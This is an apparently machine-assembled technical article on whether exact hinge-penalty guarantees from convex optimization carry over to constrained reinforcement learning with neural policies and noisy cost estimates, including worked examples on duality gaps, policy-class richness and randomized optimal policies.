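# Do exact penalty guarantees hold when a neural policy is trained on noisy estimates of expected cost?

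## What an exact penalty guarantees and what policy learning changes

Penalty methods solve a constrained optimization problem by letting the optimizer consider options that break the constraint and subtracting a penalty from their scores. With most penalties, the result only approaches the constrained solution as the penalty weight grows without limit. With an exact penalty, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions once the weight passes some finite value. This property appeals to researchers in safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error under a limit on the harm it may cause, because it would let them replace a constrained training problem with an unconstrained one. But the theory dates from the 1960s, and its cleanest results concern convex problems whose functions the optimizer can evaluate exactly, while a neural network that learns from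 sampled experience meets neither condition.

### The constrained problem

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state of the world, a probability for each available action. Every step brings a reward $r$ and a cost $c$. The expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ is the average total reward over many runs of the policy, usually with later steps discounted, and the expected cumulative cost $J_c(\pi)$ is the same average for cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem with a cost limit $d$:

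$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The limit applies to an average, so a single run may exceed it.

A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is much easier to analyse when written in terms of the policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares, so the problem becomes a linear program. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) describe this classical approach in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* and note that it does not apply when a function approximator such as a neural network represents the policy.

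Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a neural policy by policy gradients. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. It then estimates each recorded action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state, once for reward and once for cost. It adjusts the weights so that actions with high reward advantage become more likely, with some correction for cost, and then collects a new batch. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes a typical version, in which clipping keeps each update small. The algorithm never has access to the true $J_c$, only to an average over the sampled episodes.

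The running example is a small problem in which the policy makes one choice per episode. With probability $p$ it takes a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1, and otherwise it takes a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on expected cost is $d = 0.3$. Then $J_r = J_c = p$, the occupancy measure is the pair $(p, 1-p)$, and the best policy has $p = 0.3$. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the cost limit increases. Moving the limit from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the best reward from 0.30 to 0.31, so $\lambda^* = 1$.

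### Three penalties that differ

In this literature, "penalty" refers to at least three objects, each with a coefficient, the penalty weight $\kappa$. Conflating these objects causes much confusion.

The reward penalty, or fixed weighted sum, trains on $r - \kappa c$ at every step, which amounts to maximizing $J_r - \kappa J_c$. It charges for cost whether or not the policy exceeds the limit, and $d$ appears nowhere in the formula. The hinge penalty charges only for the excess:

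$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa \max(0, J_c(\pi) - d).$$

The exact penalty is zero while expected cost $J_c$ is within the limit $d$ and grows linearly above it. The quadratic penalty squares the excess, giving $\kappa \max(0, J_c - d)^2$.

In the running example, the hinge objective is $p - \kappa\max(0, p - 0.3)$. Below 0.3 its slope is 1, so more risk increases the objective. Above 0.3 its slope is $1 - \kappa$, which is negative for every $\kappa$ above 1, so the peak is at exactly 0.3 for all such $\kappa$. The quadratic version peaks where $1 = 2\kappa(p - 0.3)$, which gives $p = 0.3 + 1/(2\kappa)$, always over the limit. The reward penalty gives $(1-\kappa)p$, a straight line whose maximum is at one end or the other.

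| Weight κ | Best p, reward penalty | Best p, hinge penalty | Best p, quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | any p | any p from 0.3 to 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.305 |

Of the three, only the hinge has the right answer over a whole range of finite weights. The reward penalty at $\kappa = 1$ has $p = 0.3$ as a solution, but every other policy is also a solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this is roughly the best one can hope for from a weighted sum. In a convex problem, the constrained solution minimizes the sum when the coefficient equals the multiplier, and it is the only minimizer if the objective is strictly convex. With a hinge, the weight only has to exceed the multiplier. They argue against fixed weighted sums in deep learning, but say that classical penalties on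 the violation "fall outside our critique". Criticism of reward penalties therefore does not automatically apply to hinges, nor do theorems about hinges justify using a reward penalty.

*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives a general argument for why the quadratic penalty fails, which does not depend on this example. A smooth penalty term is zero at the solution and never negative, so its slope there is also zero. At the limit it therefore exerts no force, however large its weight, while the objective still pulls outward. The penalty pushes back only once the policy is over the limit, so the maximum of the penalized objective lies slightly beyond it, and a larger weight only reduces the distance. Only a penalty with a kink can hold the solution at the limit, unless the objective would not improve beyond the limit, in which case the constraint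 was never binding. Belouadah and colleagues do use a squared hinge, but they combine it with a multiplier that their algorithm updates during training. At a solution on the boundary, the squared term exerts no force, and the multiplier alone offsets the pull of the objective.

### What exactness means, and the convex theorem

Jiao, Phạm and Nguyen (2025), in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets*, define a penalty as exact when, for some value of the weight, the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal value and the same optimal solutions. The exactness threshold is the smallest weight above which this holds. They also prove a test for it that needs no convexity. Write $J_r^*$ for the best reward within the limit. In the language of policies, the hinge is exact at some finite weight if and only if there is a constant $\kappa_0$ with

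$$J_r(\pi) - J_r^* \;\le\; \kappa_0 \max(0, J_c(\pi) - d) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Any weight above $\kappa_0$ then gives the same solutions. The left side is the extra reward a policy gets by violating the constraint, and the right side is proportional to its excess cost. So the threshold is the most extra reward per unit of excess cost that any violating policy can obtain. In the running example, every such policy earns $p - 0.3$ extra reward for an excess cost of $p - 0.3$, so the ratio is 1. If the excess is squared, the ratio becomes $1/(p - 0.3)$, which has no upper bound as $p$ approaches 0.3. No finite weight therefore makes the quadratic penalty exact.

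Convexity enters as a way to guarantee that the exchange rate is bounded, and to say what the bound is. The classical theorem, in the form that Milosevic and colleagues prove, takes a concave objective, a convex constraint function and a compact set of options, and assumes the Slater condition: some policy has expected cost strictly below the limit. If $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier at a solution, then for every $\kappa > \lambda^*$ the hinge-penalized problem and the constrained problem have identical sets of solutions. The proof rests on a zero duality gap, meaning that the best value of the constrained problem equals the best value of its Lagrangian dual. (The Lagrangian is $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$; the dual maximizes it over policies and then picks the $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes this maximum smallest.)

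The strict inequality matters because at equality every policy that breaks the limit can be a solution along with the constrained optimum, as the table's row for $\kappa = 1$ shows. Milosevic and colleagues nevertheless write the condition as "greater than or equal" when they apply the theorem to their own algorithm.

The Slater condition also bounds the multiplier. Rajoriya, Pradhan and Rajawat (2025), in *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints*, use the standard bound, which is the amount by which any strictly feasible point's objective falls short of the optimum, divided by that point's margin below the limit. In the running example, the always-safe policy has a shortfall of 0.3 and a margin of 0.3, so the bound is 1, which equals $\lambda^*$.

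Exact penalties are usually credited to Eremin (1966) and Zangwill (1967). Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* showed that a concave problem reduces to a single unconstrained maximization. Pietrzykowski followed in 1969, and Han and Mangasarian later treated strict local solutions of smooth problems. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the idea further back, to the "big-M" device of linear programming. He also stresses that a finite exact weight exists around a solution if and only if the problem is calm there, which means that small shifts of the constraint cannot improve the objective at an unbounded rate.

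### What changes when the policy is a neural network

**Nonconvexity in the weights.** Expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, but training updates $\theta$, and the map from $\theta$ to occupancy is nonlinear. Even the running example loses its convexity if a single weight sets the risk through a sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The solution stays the same in that case because each $p$ corresponds to exactly one $\theta$, but this is not guaranteed for a network of fixed size.

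A one-dimensional problem that Ramirez and colleagues use against weighted sums shows how much this can matter. The problem is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. They prove that no coefficient on $\sin x$ recovers the solution. A hinge penalty does recover it, but the weight may have to be well above the multiplier $\lambda^*$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the solution is $x = \pi/6$, where the objective is 0.866 and $\lambda^*$ is 0.577. The endpoint $x = \pi/2$ has objective 0 and exceeds the limit by 0.5, so a hinge of weight $\kappa$ makes it worse than the true solution only if $0.5\kappa > 0.866$, which requires $\kappa > 1.73$, three times the multiplier. At $\kappa = 1$, which is still above $\lambda^*$, the true solution is only a local optimum, and the global optimum breaks the limit by as much as possible. Dolgopolik's theory distinguishes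 these two cases as local and global exactness, which hardly differ in a convex problem.

Some authors recover the convex result by assuming a condition that convexity would have supplied. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, proves that the hinge penalty is exact over trained parameters if, for some fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is at least the constrained optimum at every parameter setting. The cosine problem violates this condition. Checking it for a real network would require knowing the global minimum of the Lagrangian over all weights, and finding that minimum is about as hard as solving the original problem.

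Even when the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions, training may not reach them. Classical exactness concerns global optima, but gradient training finds, at best, a stationary point, meaning a parameter setting at which the (sub)gradient gives no direction of improvement. Such a point need not be a global optimum, or even feasible. The convergence results of Belouadah and colleagues for their own method bound how fast the gradient shrinks and guarantee only an approximate stationary point of a surrogate problem.

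**Costs known only through samples.** The hinge acts on the expected cost $J_c$, but the algorithm has only an estimate of it, so a batch average can exceed the limit when the expected cost does not. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that both hinge and quadratic penalties also need a separate estimate for the constraint's gradient, and that the mismatch between the two estimates introduces bias. A per-violation penalty avoids estimating the average by penalizing each unsafe step, episode or response separately. This differs from a hinge on $J_c$, and the theorem above does not cover it because the constraint in a CMDP is on the average.

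**A kink under noisy gradients.** The slope of the hinge objective jumps at the limit. With $\kappa = 30$, the value Milosevic and colleagues use in their experiments, the slope in the running example would go from $+1$ just below 0.3 to $-29$ just above it. Because the slope doesn't shrink near the peak, as it would for a smooth objective, a fixed step size keeps moving the policy back and forth across the limit. Optimization researchers knew of this difficulty long before neural policies. In 1991, Burke described the use of nondifferentiable penalties in algorithms as a controversy far from settled.

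The convex case is now fairly well understood. Rajoriya and colleagues prove that stochastic methods built on a hinge converge at rates close to those of unconstrained stochastic gradient descent. However, they assume a strongly convex objective, and their noise is milder because each step draws one constraint at random from a long list and evaluates it exactly. A CMDP may have just one constraint, whose value is uncertain.

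**The multiplier is unknown and can change.** The theorem requires a weight above $\lambda^*$, but $\lambda^*$ is determined by the solution that training is supposed to find. It also depends on the units. If the risky action's reward were 2 instead of 1, the multiplier would be 2, and a weight of 1.5 that worked before would now give a policy that takes the risk every time. Practical algorithms also solve a new small problem at every update, extrapolating the next policy's cost from the current policy's data. The exactness result that Milosevic and colleagues prove for their algorithm concerns one such update, optimized over all policies rather than network weights. Its multiplier applies only to that update, so a weight large enough for one update may be too small for the next.

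The theorem gives no reason to avoid a very large $\kappa$, since every weight above $\lambda^*$ gives the same solutions. In deep reinforcement learning, however, Belouadah and colleagues report that badly tuned penalty factors lead either to persistent violations or to overly conservative policies. The theorem explains the violations as the result of a weight below $\lambda^*$, but it doesn't explain the conservative policies, which must come from something in training.

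## Why exactness holds over the set of all policies

The hinge penalty is exact for a CMDP when the optimizer can choose from all policies. The convex theorem does not apply directly, because expected reward and expected cost are nonconvex functions of the policy. But the problem is linear in the occupancy measure, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost limit. A finite penalty weight can then outweigh any reward gained by exceeding the limit.

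### Two ways to average policies

Suppose the running example has a second decision. The agent first enters a room with probability $q$, and only inside the room can it take the risky action, which it does with probability $p$. The risky action still brings reward 1 and cost 1, so $J_r = J_c = qp$. If the limit is 0.1, the policy with $q = 1$ and $p = 0.1$ and the policy with $q = 0.1$ and $p = 1$ both meet it. The policy halfway between them has $q = p = 0.55$ and an expected cost of about 0.30, three times the limit. The policies that meet the limit therefore do not form a convex set.

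The agent could instead toss a coin at the start of each episode to choose which of the two policies to follow. Its expected cost would then be 0.1, the average of the two policies' costs. Under the coin toss, the agent enters the room in 55% of episodes and takes the risky action in 10% of all episodes, so a single policy with $q = 0.55$ and $p = 0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$ has the same effect. The policy therefore stays within the limit if we average how often the agent enters the room and takes the risky action, but not if we average the action probabilities.

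The occupancy measure records how often things happen. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, set out the general version, which goes back to Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$, $P(s \mid s', a')$ the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The occupancy measure $\rho$ of every policy satisfies, for each state $s$,

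$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

The left side is the share of time spent in $s$, and the right side adds up the contributions from each way of reaching $s$. Conversely, any nonnegative $\rho$ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely the one that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. Since the equations are linear, a weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the set of occupancy measures is convex.

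Solving the resulting linear program requires the transition probabilities, which a learning algorithm usually lacks, as Bai and colleagues note. The exactness argument doesn't depend on these probabilities, because it requires only that the set be convex.

It matters that the set contains all policies. For example, two agents that act independently cannot share a coin toss, so they cannot produce every average of their joint policies. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) deals with this case, where the duality gap can be positive even without a neural network. A gap can also open when the transition probabilities are uncertain, as in a worked example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025).

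### The perturbation function and the zero duality gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a CMDP has no duality gap if rewards and costs per step are bounded and the Slater condition holds. States and actions may be continuous, as long as they lie in compact sets. The proof uses the perturbation function $v(d)$, the highest expected reward achievable with expected cost at most $d$. In the one-step running example, $v(d) = d$ up to $d = 1$ and stays at 1 after that.

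The main step is to show that $v$ is concave. Take two limits, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the best policy for each. Average their occupancy measures with weights $w$ and $1-w$. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy has this average as its occupancy measure. By linearity, that policy has expected cost at most $wd_1 + (1-w)d_2$ and expected reward $wv(d_1) + (1-w)v(d_2)$. The best policy for the averaged limit does at least as well, so

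$$v\big(wd_1 + (1-w)d_2\big) \;\ge\; w\,v(d_1) + (1-w)\,v(d_2).$$

Paternain and colleagues then apply the Fenchel–Moreau theorem from convex analysis, which implies that the duality gap is zero when $v$ is concave and the Slater condition holds.

The last step is easy to picture. Grouping policies by their expected cost $d'$ turns the maximum of the Lagrangian into a maximum over cost levels:

$$\max_\pi \big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda(J_c(\pi) - d)\big] = \max_{d'} \big[v(d') - \lambda(d'-d)\big].$$

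Setting $d' = d$ shows that the result is never below $v(d)$. It equals $v(d)$ when a line of slope $\lambda$ through the point $(d, v(d))$ lies on or above the graph of $v$. A concave function has such a line at every interior point of its range of limits, and the slope of that line is the multiplier $\lambda^*$.

The Slater condition places $d$ in the interior, and without it the line can be vertical. Suppose the agent picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with reward $x$ and cost $x^2$, and the limit is 0. Then $v(d) = \sqrt{d}$, which is concave but infinitely steep at 0. The duality gap is still zero because the dual value approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite multiplier attains it. For any weight $\kappa$ above one half, the hinge objective $x - \kappa x^2$ peaks at $x = 1/(2\kappa)$, so the solution breaks the limit however large $\kappa$ is. Exactness therefore requires a finite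 multiplier as well as a zero gap, and the Slater condition supplies one.

### A test for exactness

The perturbation function also reduces the question about the hinge to one about a single curve. Among policies within the limit, the best hinge objective is $v(d)$, since they pay no penalty. A policy with expected cost $d' > d$ earns at most $v(d')$ and pays $\kappa(d'-d)$. Hence

$$\max_\pi \big[J_r(\pi) - \kappa\max(0, J_c(\pi) - d)\big] = \max_{d' \ge d}\big[v(d') - \kappa(d'-d)\big].$$

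The two sides are equal because the policy that attains $v(d')$ has cost at most $d'$, so it pays no more than $\kappa(d'-d)$. The penalized optimum is $v(d)$ if and only if $v(d') - v(d) \le \kappa(d'-d)$ for every $d' > d$. If the inequality is strict, every policy over the limit scores below $v(d)$, and the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions. The exactness threshold is then

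$$\bar\kappa = \sup_{d' > d} \frac{v(d') - v(d)}{d' - d}.$$

This is the test of Jiao and colleagues, with the many policies at each cost level replaced by the best one.

For a general $v$, the supremum could occur anywhere, perhaps at a policy that far exceeds the limit and earns a high return. When $v$ is concave, the ratio never increases as $d'$ moves away from $d$, so the largest ratio is the slope of $v$ just above the limit. The multiplier $\lambda^*$, though a local quantity, is therefore the threshold weight for deterring violations of every size.

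Where $v$ has a corner, many multipliers solve the dual problem, and the weight needs only to exceed the smallest. If the one-step running example had a third action with reward 0.6 and cost 0.3, $v$ would rise with slope 2 up to a limit of 0.3 and with slope 0.57 beyond it. At a limit of 0.3, every multiplier from 0.57 to 2 would solve the dual, and the hinge would be exact for weights above 0.57. Tightening the limit slightly, to 0.29, would more than triple that threshold, to 2.

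Milosevic and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing scores directly, without a perturbation function. Their theorem concerns convex problems, but the proof carries over to policies almost word for word. Take a policy $\pi$ that breaks the limit, a solution $\pi^*$ and a weight $\kappa > \lambda^*$. Then

$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa(J_c(\pi) - d) \;<\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda^*(J_c(\pi) - d) \;\le\; J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda^*(J_c(\pi^*) - d) \;=\; J_r(\pi^*).$$

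The first inequality holds because the excess cost is positive and $\kappa$ exceeds $\lambda^*$. The second holds because $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. The final equality holds because either the limit binds or $\lambda^*$ is zero. The argument uses convexity only for the second inequality, which the theorem of Paternain and colleagues gives for all policies in a CMDP. With several limits, the argument works if each hinge has a weight above the multiplier of its limit.

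Their June 2025 exactness result for a single update of their algorithm needs no occupancy measures, because the estimated changes in reward and cost are linear in the action probabilities when the update holds the distribution of visited states fixed. The occupancy-measure argument also covers the true $J_r$ and $J_c$, where that distribution changes with the policy.

Over all policies, the exactness threshold is at most the Slater bound on the multiplier, which is a safe policy's reward shortfall divided by its margin $\xi$ below the limit. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses such a bound to calculate how much reward an agent loses when it acts on a limited stretch of its history. In that setting, loosening the limit by $z$ raises the best reward by at most $z/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, which is the exactness inequality with weight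 $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. The bound can be very loose, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\xi = 0.1$ the weight is 1,000, however small the true multiplier is.

### Exact penalties despite a duality gap

A zero duality gap requires a line that stays above $v$ on both sides of the limit. The hinge requires this only to the right of the limit, because it does not reward a policy for reducing its cost below the limit. The hinge can therefore be exact even when the duality gap is positive.

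The cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, with $-\cos x$ as the reward and $\sin x$ as the cost, gives $v(d) = -\sqrt{1-d^2}$, which is convex, whereas a CMDP over all policies would have a concave function. At a limit of 0.5, a line through the point on $v$ must have slope at most 0.268 to stay above $v$ to the left and at least 1.732 to stay above it to the right, so no line does both. The constrained optimum is $-0.866$ and the dual value is $-0.5$, a gap of 0.366. The hinge penalty is still exact for every weight above 1.732.

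A crude model of a network with limited resolution behaves the same way. Suppose the policy in the one-step running example can set its risk probability only to 0, 0.2, 0.31 or 1. The best choice within the limit of 0.3 is 0.2, but choosing 0.31 earns 0.11 more and exceeds the limit by only 0.01. The table compares the original example with these two problems.

| Quantity at the limit | Running example, all policies | Cosine problem | Four risk levels |
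|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of v just above the limit | 1 | 0.577 | 0 |
| Multiplier that solves the dual | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slater bound from the safest option | 1 | 0.268 | 0.667 |
| Exactness threshold of the hinge | 1 | 1.732 | 11 |
| Duality gap | 0 | 0.366 | 0.1 |

Over all policies, the first four quantities agree in this example, so it hardly matters which one a designer estimates. In the other two problems, every estimate is smaller than the weight needed for exactness. So a hinge penalty can still be exact over a restricted set of policies even when the easy way of finding its weight fails. If there are finitely many policies and at least one is within the limit, some finite weight always works, because there are only finitely many ratios to check. That weight can still be very large if a policy breaks the limit very slightly and earns much more reward than those within it.

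### Policies that a network can represent

A network of fixed size represents only some policies, and averages of their occupancy measures may fall outside that class. The proof of concavity then fails, and, as *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) notes, strong duality need not hold for a general policy class. Paternain and colleagues show that the damage is small when the class is rich. They call a class $\epsilon$-universal if, for every policy $\pi$, some setting of the weights $\theta$ gives a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose action probabilities differ from those of $\pi$ by a total of at most $\epsilon$ in every state. Let $D_\theta$ be the best value of the dual problem over the class, and let $B_r$ and $B_c$ be the largest reward and cost per step in absolute value. Their bound is

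$$v(d) \;\ge\; D_\theta \;\ge\; v(d) - (B_r + \lambda_\epsilon B_c)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the multiplier of the problem over all policies with a slightly tighter limit.

The bound comes from tightening the limit by $\eta = B_c\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the most that imitation errors can add to the expected cost, and having the network imitate the best policy under the tighter limit. The network's policy then meets the original limit despite its errors. It loses at most $\lambda_\epsilon\eta$ in reward because of the tighter limit, and at most $B_r\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ because of the errors. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because an early mistake changes which states the agent reaches later.

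The published formula needs a correction. Paternain and colleagues define expected reward as a discounted sum, but the rate $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is right only when that sum is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, as occupancy measures are. For the unscaled sum, their lemma on occupancy measures gives $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it quits, $\gamma = 0.99$, no constraint is binding, and every policy in the class quits with probability at least 0.0005 per step. This class has $\epsilon = 0.001$. Restricting the agent to this class lowers the best discounted reward from 100 to about 95.3, a loss of 4.7, while the published formula gives a bound of only 0.1.

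Even on the rescaled values, the guarantee requires a very rich policy class. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the multiplier is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $\epsilon = 0.01$ allows a loss of 2, which is more than the largest possible reward. Reducing that loss to 0.1 requires $\epsilon = 0.0005$. Many common policy networks cannot come close to this accuracy. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in the literature often output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a policy cannot split its probability between a sharp left turn and a sharp right turn. It can match one of the two peaks, which leaves $\epsilon$ at about 1 on a scale whose maximum is 2.

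They also tested the effect of coarseness in a small grid world, where the agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They made the policy, a table of action probabilities, coarser by making groups of neighbouring cells share the same entry. The duality gap grew as the groups grew, and with the coarsest table the agent could not learn a successful policy. This agrees with the direction of the bound, though a grid world with four actions gives little idea of the size of the gap in a large network.

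Later work has mostly reused this bound or adapted it to other settings. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) cites the 2019 theorem and keeps its order, $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For constrained supervised learning, a lemma in *Everywhere Learning* (2026) relates the duality gap to the product of the model class's error in approximating a richer class and the losses' sensitivity to changes in the prediction.

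For language models, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ can disappear from the bound, but part of the dependence on the horizon moves into the network's approximation error. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole response as one action, chosen once per prompt. Its objective also penalizes, with weight $\beta$, the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from a reference model. The paper bounds the gap by $(\beta + B + B\lVert\lambda\rVert_1)\,\nu$, where $B$ bounds the reward and constraint signals, $\lambda$ is the vector of multipliers of a nearby problem, and $\nu$ measures how closely the network can match any distribution over responses. Because $\nu$ refers to entire responses, errors in single tokens add up, and an error of 0.001 per token could reach 0.3 over a response of 300 tokens. The experiments measure how often the model writes correct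 database queries, so $\nu$ is unknown for these networks. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang et al., 2025) proves that dual-based training can find an optimal constrained policy up to a similar parametrization gap, and it bounds the error in the constraints as well as in the objective.

A small duality gap means that the primal and dual optimal values are close, but it does not ensure that the policy maximizing the Lagrangian is nearly feasible, as *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out. The constraint error needs a separate bound, and in that paper near-feasibility depends on the curvature of the dual function.

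For the hinge, a bound on the violation follows directly from the concavity of $v$ over all policies. Let $v_\theta(d)$ be the best reward within the limit for the network class, and let $\Delta = v(d) - v_\theta(d)$ be what the class loses. If the best network policy under the hinge has cost $d' > d$, its score is at least $v_\theta(d)$, so

$$v_\theta(d) \;\le\; v(d') - \kappa(d'-d) \;\le\; v(d) - (\kappa - \lambda^*)(d'-d),$$

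and therefore $d' - d \le \Delta/(\kappa - \lambda^*)$. The excess cost is small if the class loses little reward or if the weight is large. With four risk levels, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda^* = 1$, so a weight of 5 guarantees an excess of at most 0.025, and the actual excess is 0.01. Above a weight of 11, the guarantee falls below 0.01, the smallest excess available, and the best policy stays within the limit. So a weight beyond the multiplier, which adds nothing over all policies, does improve the guarantee for a network.

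This bound also requires less of the network than $\epsilon$-universality does. A network that cannot approximate most policies may still have a small $\Delta$ if it can represent a good policy for the given limit. Universality is a convenient assumption for a proof, but the hinge may still work in practice without it.

Other analyses measure the richness of the policy class during training. In *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024), the reward shortfall and the constraint violation each include a term proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$, which more data cannot remove. The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the error left when the policy's own gradient features are used to predict the advantages of actions. It is zero for a softmax table with an entry for every state and action, and positive for a restricted class.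 The proof uses strong duality for the problem over all policies, because strong duality is not available for the network class. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) bounds the multiplier of the parameterized problem. That bound does not give a safe hinge weight, since with four risk levels the multiplier is 1 and the threshold is 11.

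### Global optima and exact expectations

All these results compare the best policies of two problems. For their algorithm, Paternain and colleagues assume that the reinforcement learning step comes within a fixed $\delta$ of the maximum Lagrangian for every multiplier, and this $\delta$ enters the final error unchanged. They could check the assumption in the grid world, where a shortest-path algorithm finds the true maximum, but no such algorithm is available for a large network. The duality gap effectively vanished with the shortest-path algorithm. With a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and should settle only near zero.

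The perturbation function also refers to true expected costs, whereas training has only batch averages.

The concavity of $v$ also does not guarantee a nonzero gradient wherever the policy can be improved. In the two-step example, a policy with $q = p = 0$ earns nothing, and mixing in any amount of a policy that enters the room and takes the risky action would raise its reward. But the gradient of $qp$ is zero at that point, so training that starts there never changes the policy.

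## Randomized optimal policies that no fixed reward penalty recovers

When the constrained optimum of a CMDP has to randomize, a designer who knows the multiplier $\lambda^*$ still cannot recover that optimum by subtracting $\lambda^* c$ from the reward and running ordinary reinforcement learning. This is true even though a CMDP over all policies has no duality gap. With weight $\lambda^*$, the optimum ties with policies that break the limit, and with any other weight it is not optimal for the penalized reward.

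### Why a cost limit can force a policy to randomize

A decision problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that takes a fixed action in each state, because some action in each state is at least as good as the others. This reasoning can fail when average cost is limited. In the running example, the two deterministic policies have expected costs of 0 and 1. Only the first meets the limit of 0.3, and it earns nothing. A policy that takes the risk 30% of the time also meets the limit and earns 0.3.

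Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, worked out how much randomness one limit can require. They consider a system with finitely many states that runs indefinitely under a limit on its long-run average cost, and assume that one particular state is reachable from all the others under every deterministic policy. For each value of $\lambda$, some deterministic policy maximizes the average of $r - \lambda c$, and its cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows. If its cost equals the limit at some $\lambda$, that policy is optimal for the constrained problem. Otherwise, the cost jumps over the limit at a critical $\lambda$, where two policies are both maximizers, one with cost above the limit and one with cost below it. If an agent chooses randomly between them at every step, its average cost varies continuously with the probability of choosing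 the first, so some probability meets the limit exactly. The resulting policy is optimal among all policies, even those that use the whole history. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross show further that some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

This number comes from the linear program over occupancy measures, which has one equation for each state the policy visits and one for the cost limit. A corner solution has at most as many nonzero variables as equations. Each visited state needs at least one action with a nonzero share, which leaves room for one extra action, and each further limit allows one more. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that $K$ limits on average costs never require randomizing in more than $K$ states, provided every deterministic policy settles into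 a single set of recurring states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives the same count for discounted costs, and *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a version for clinical trials from theorems in Altman's 1999 book.

The right amount of randomness also depends on where episodes start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and otherwise on the right. Moving from left to right earns 1 in reward but uses 1 unit of budget, while starting on the right earns 1 in reward and adds 1 unit of budget. The average budget must not be negative, so when $\beta$ exceeds one half, the best policy stays on the left with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$. This probability is one third for $\beta = 0.6$ and three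 quarters for $\beta = 0.8$, so a policy tuned to the first starting distribution exceeds the budget under the second.

Designers might prefer to avoid randomness, and the post grants that randomized policies raise problems of accountability and explainability. But restricting the search to deterministic policies can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best and worst policies. It also makes the search harder, because deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, a result the post credits to Feinberg, whereas the same question over all policies can be answered with a linear program.

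### Why a fixed weight cannot single out the mixture

In this section, $\lambda$ denotes both the Lagrangian coefficient and the weight of the reward penalty, and $\kappa$ denotes the weight of the hinge. In the running example, the objective under a reward penalty is $p(1-\lambda)$, which is highest at $p = 1$ when $\lambda < 1$ and at $p = 0$ when $\lambda > 1$. When $\lambda = 1$, every $p$ ties. Adding the constant $\lambda d$ then gives the correct optimal value, 0.3, but this value doesn't determine which $p$ to choose.

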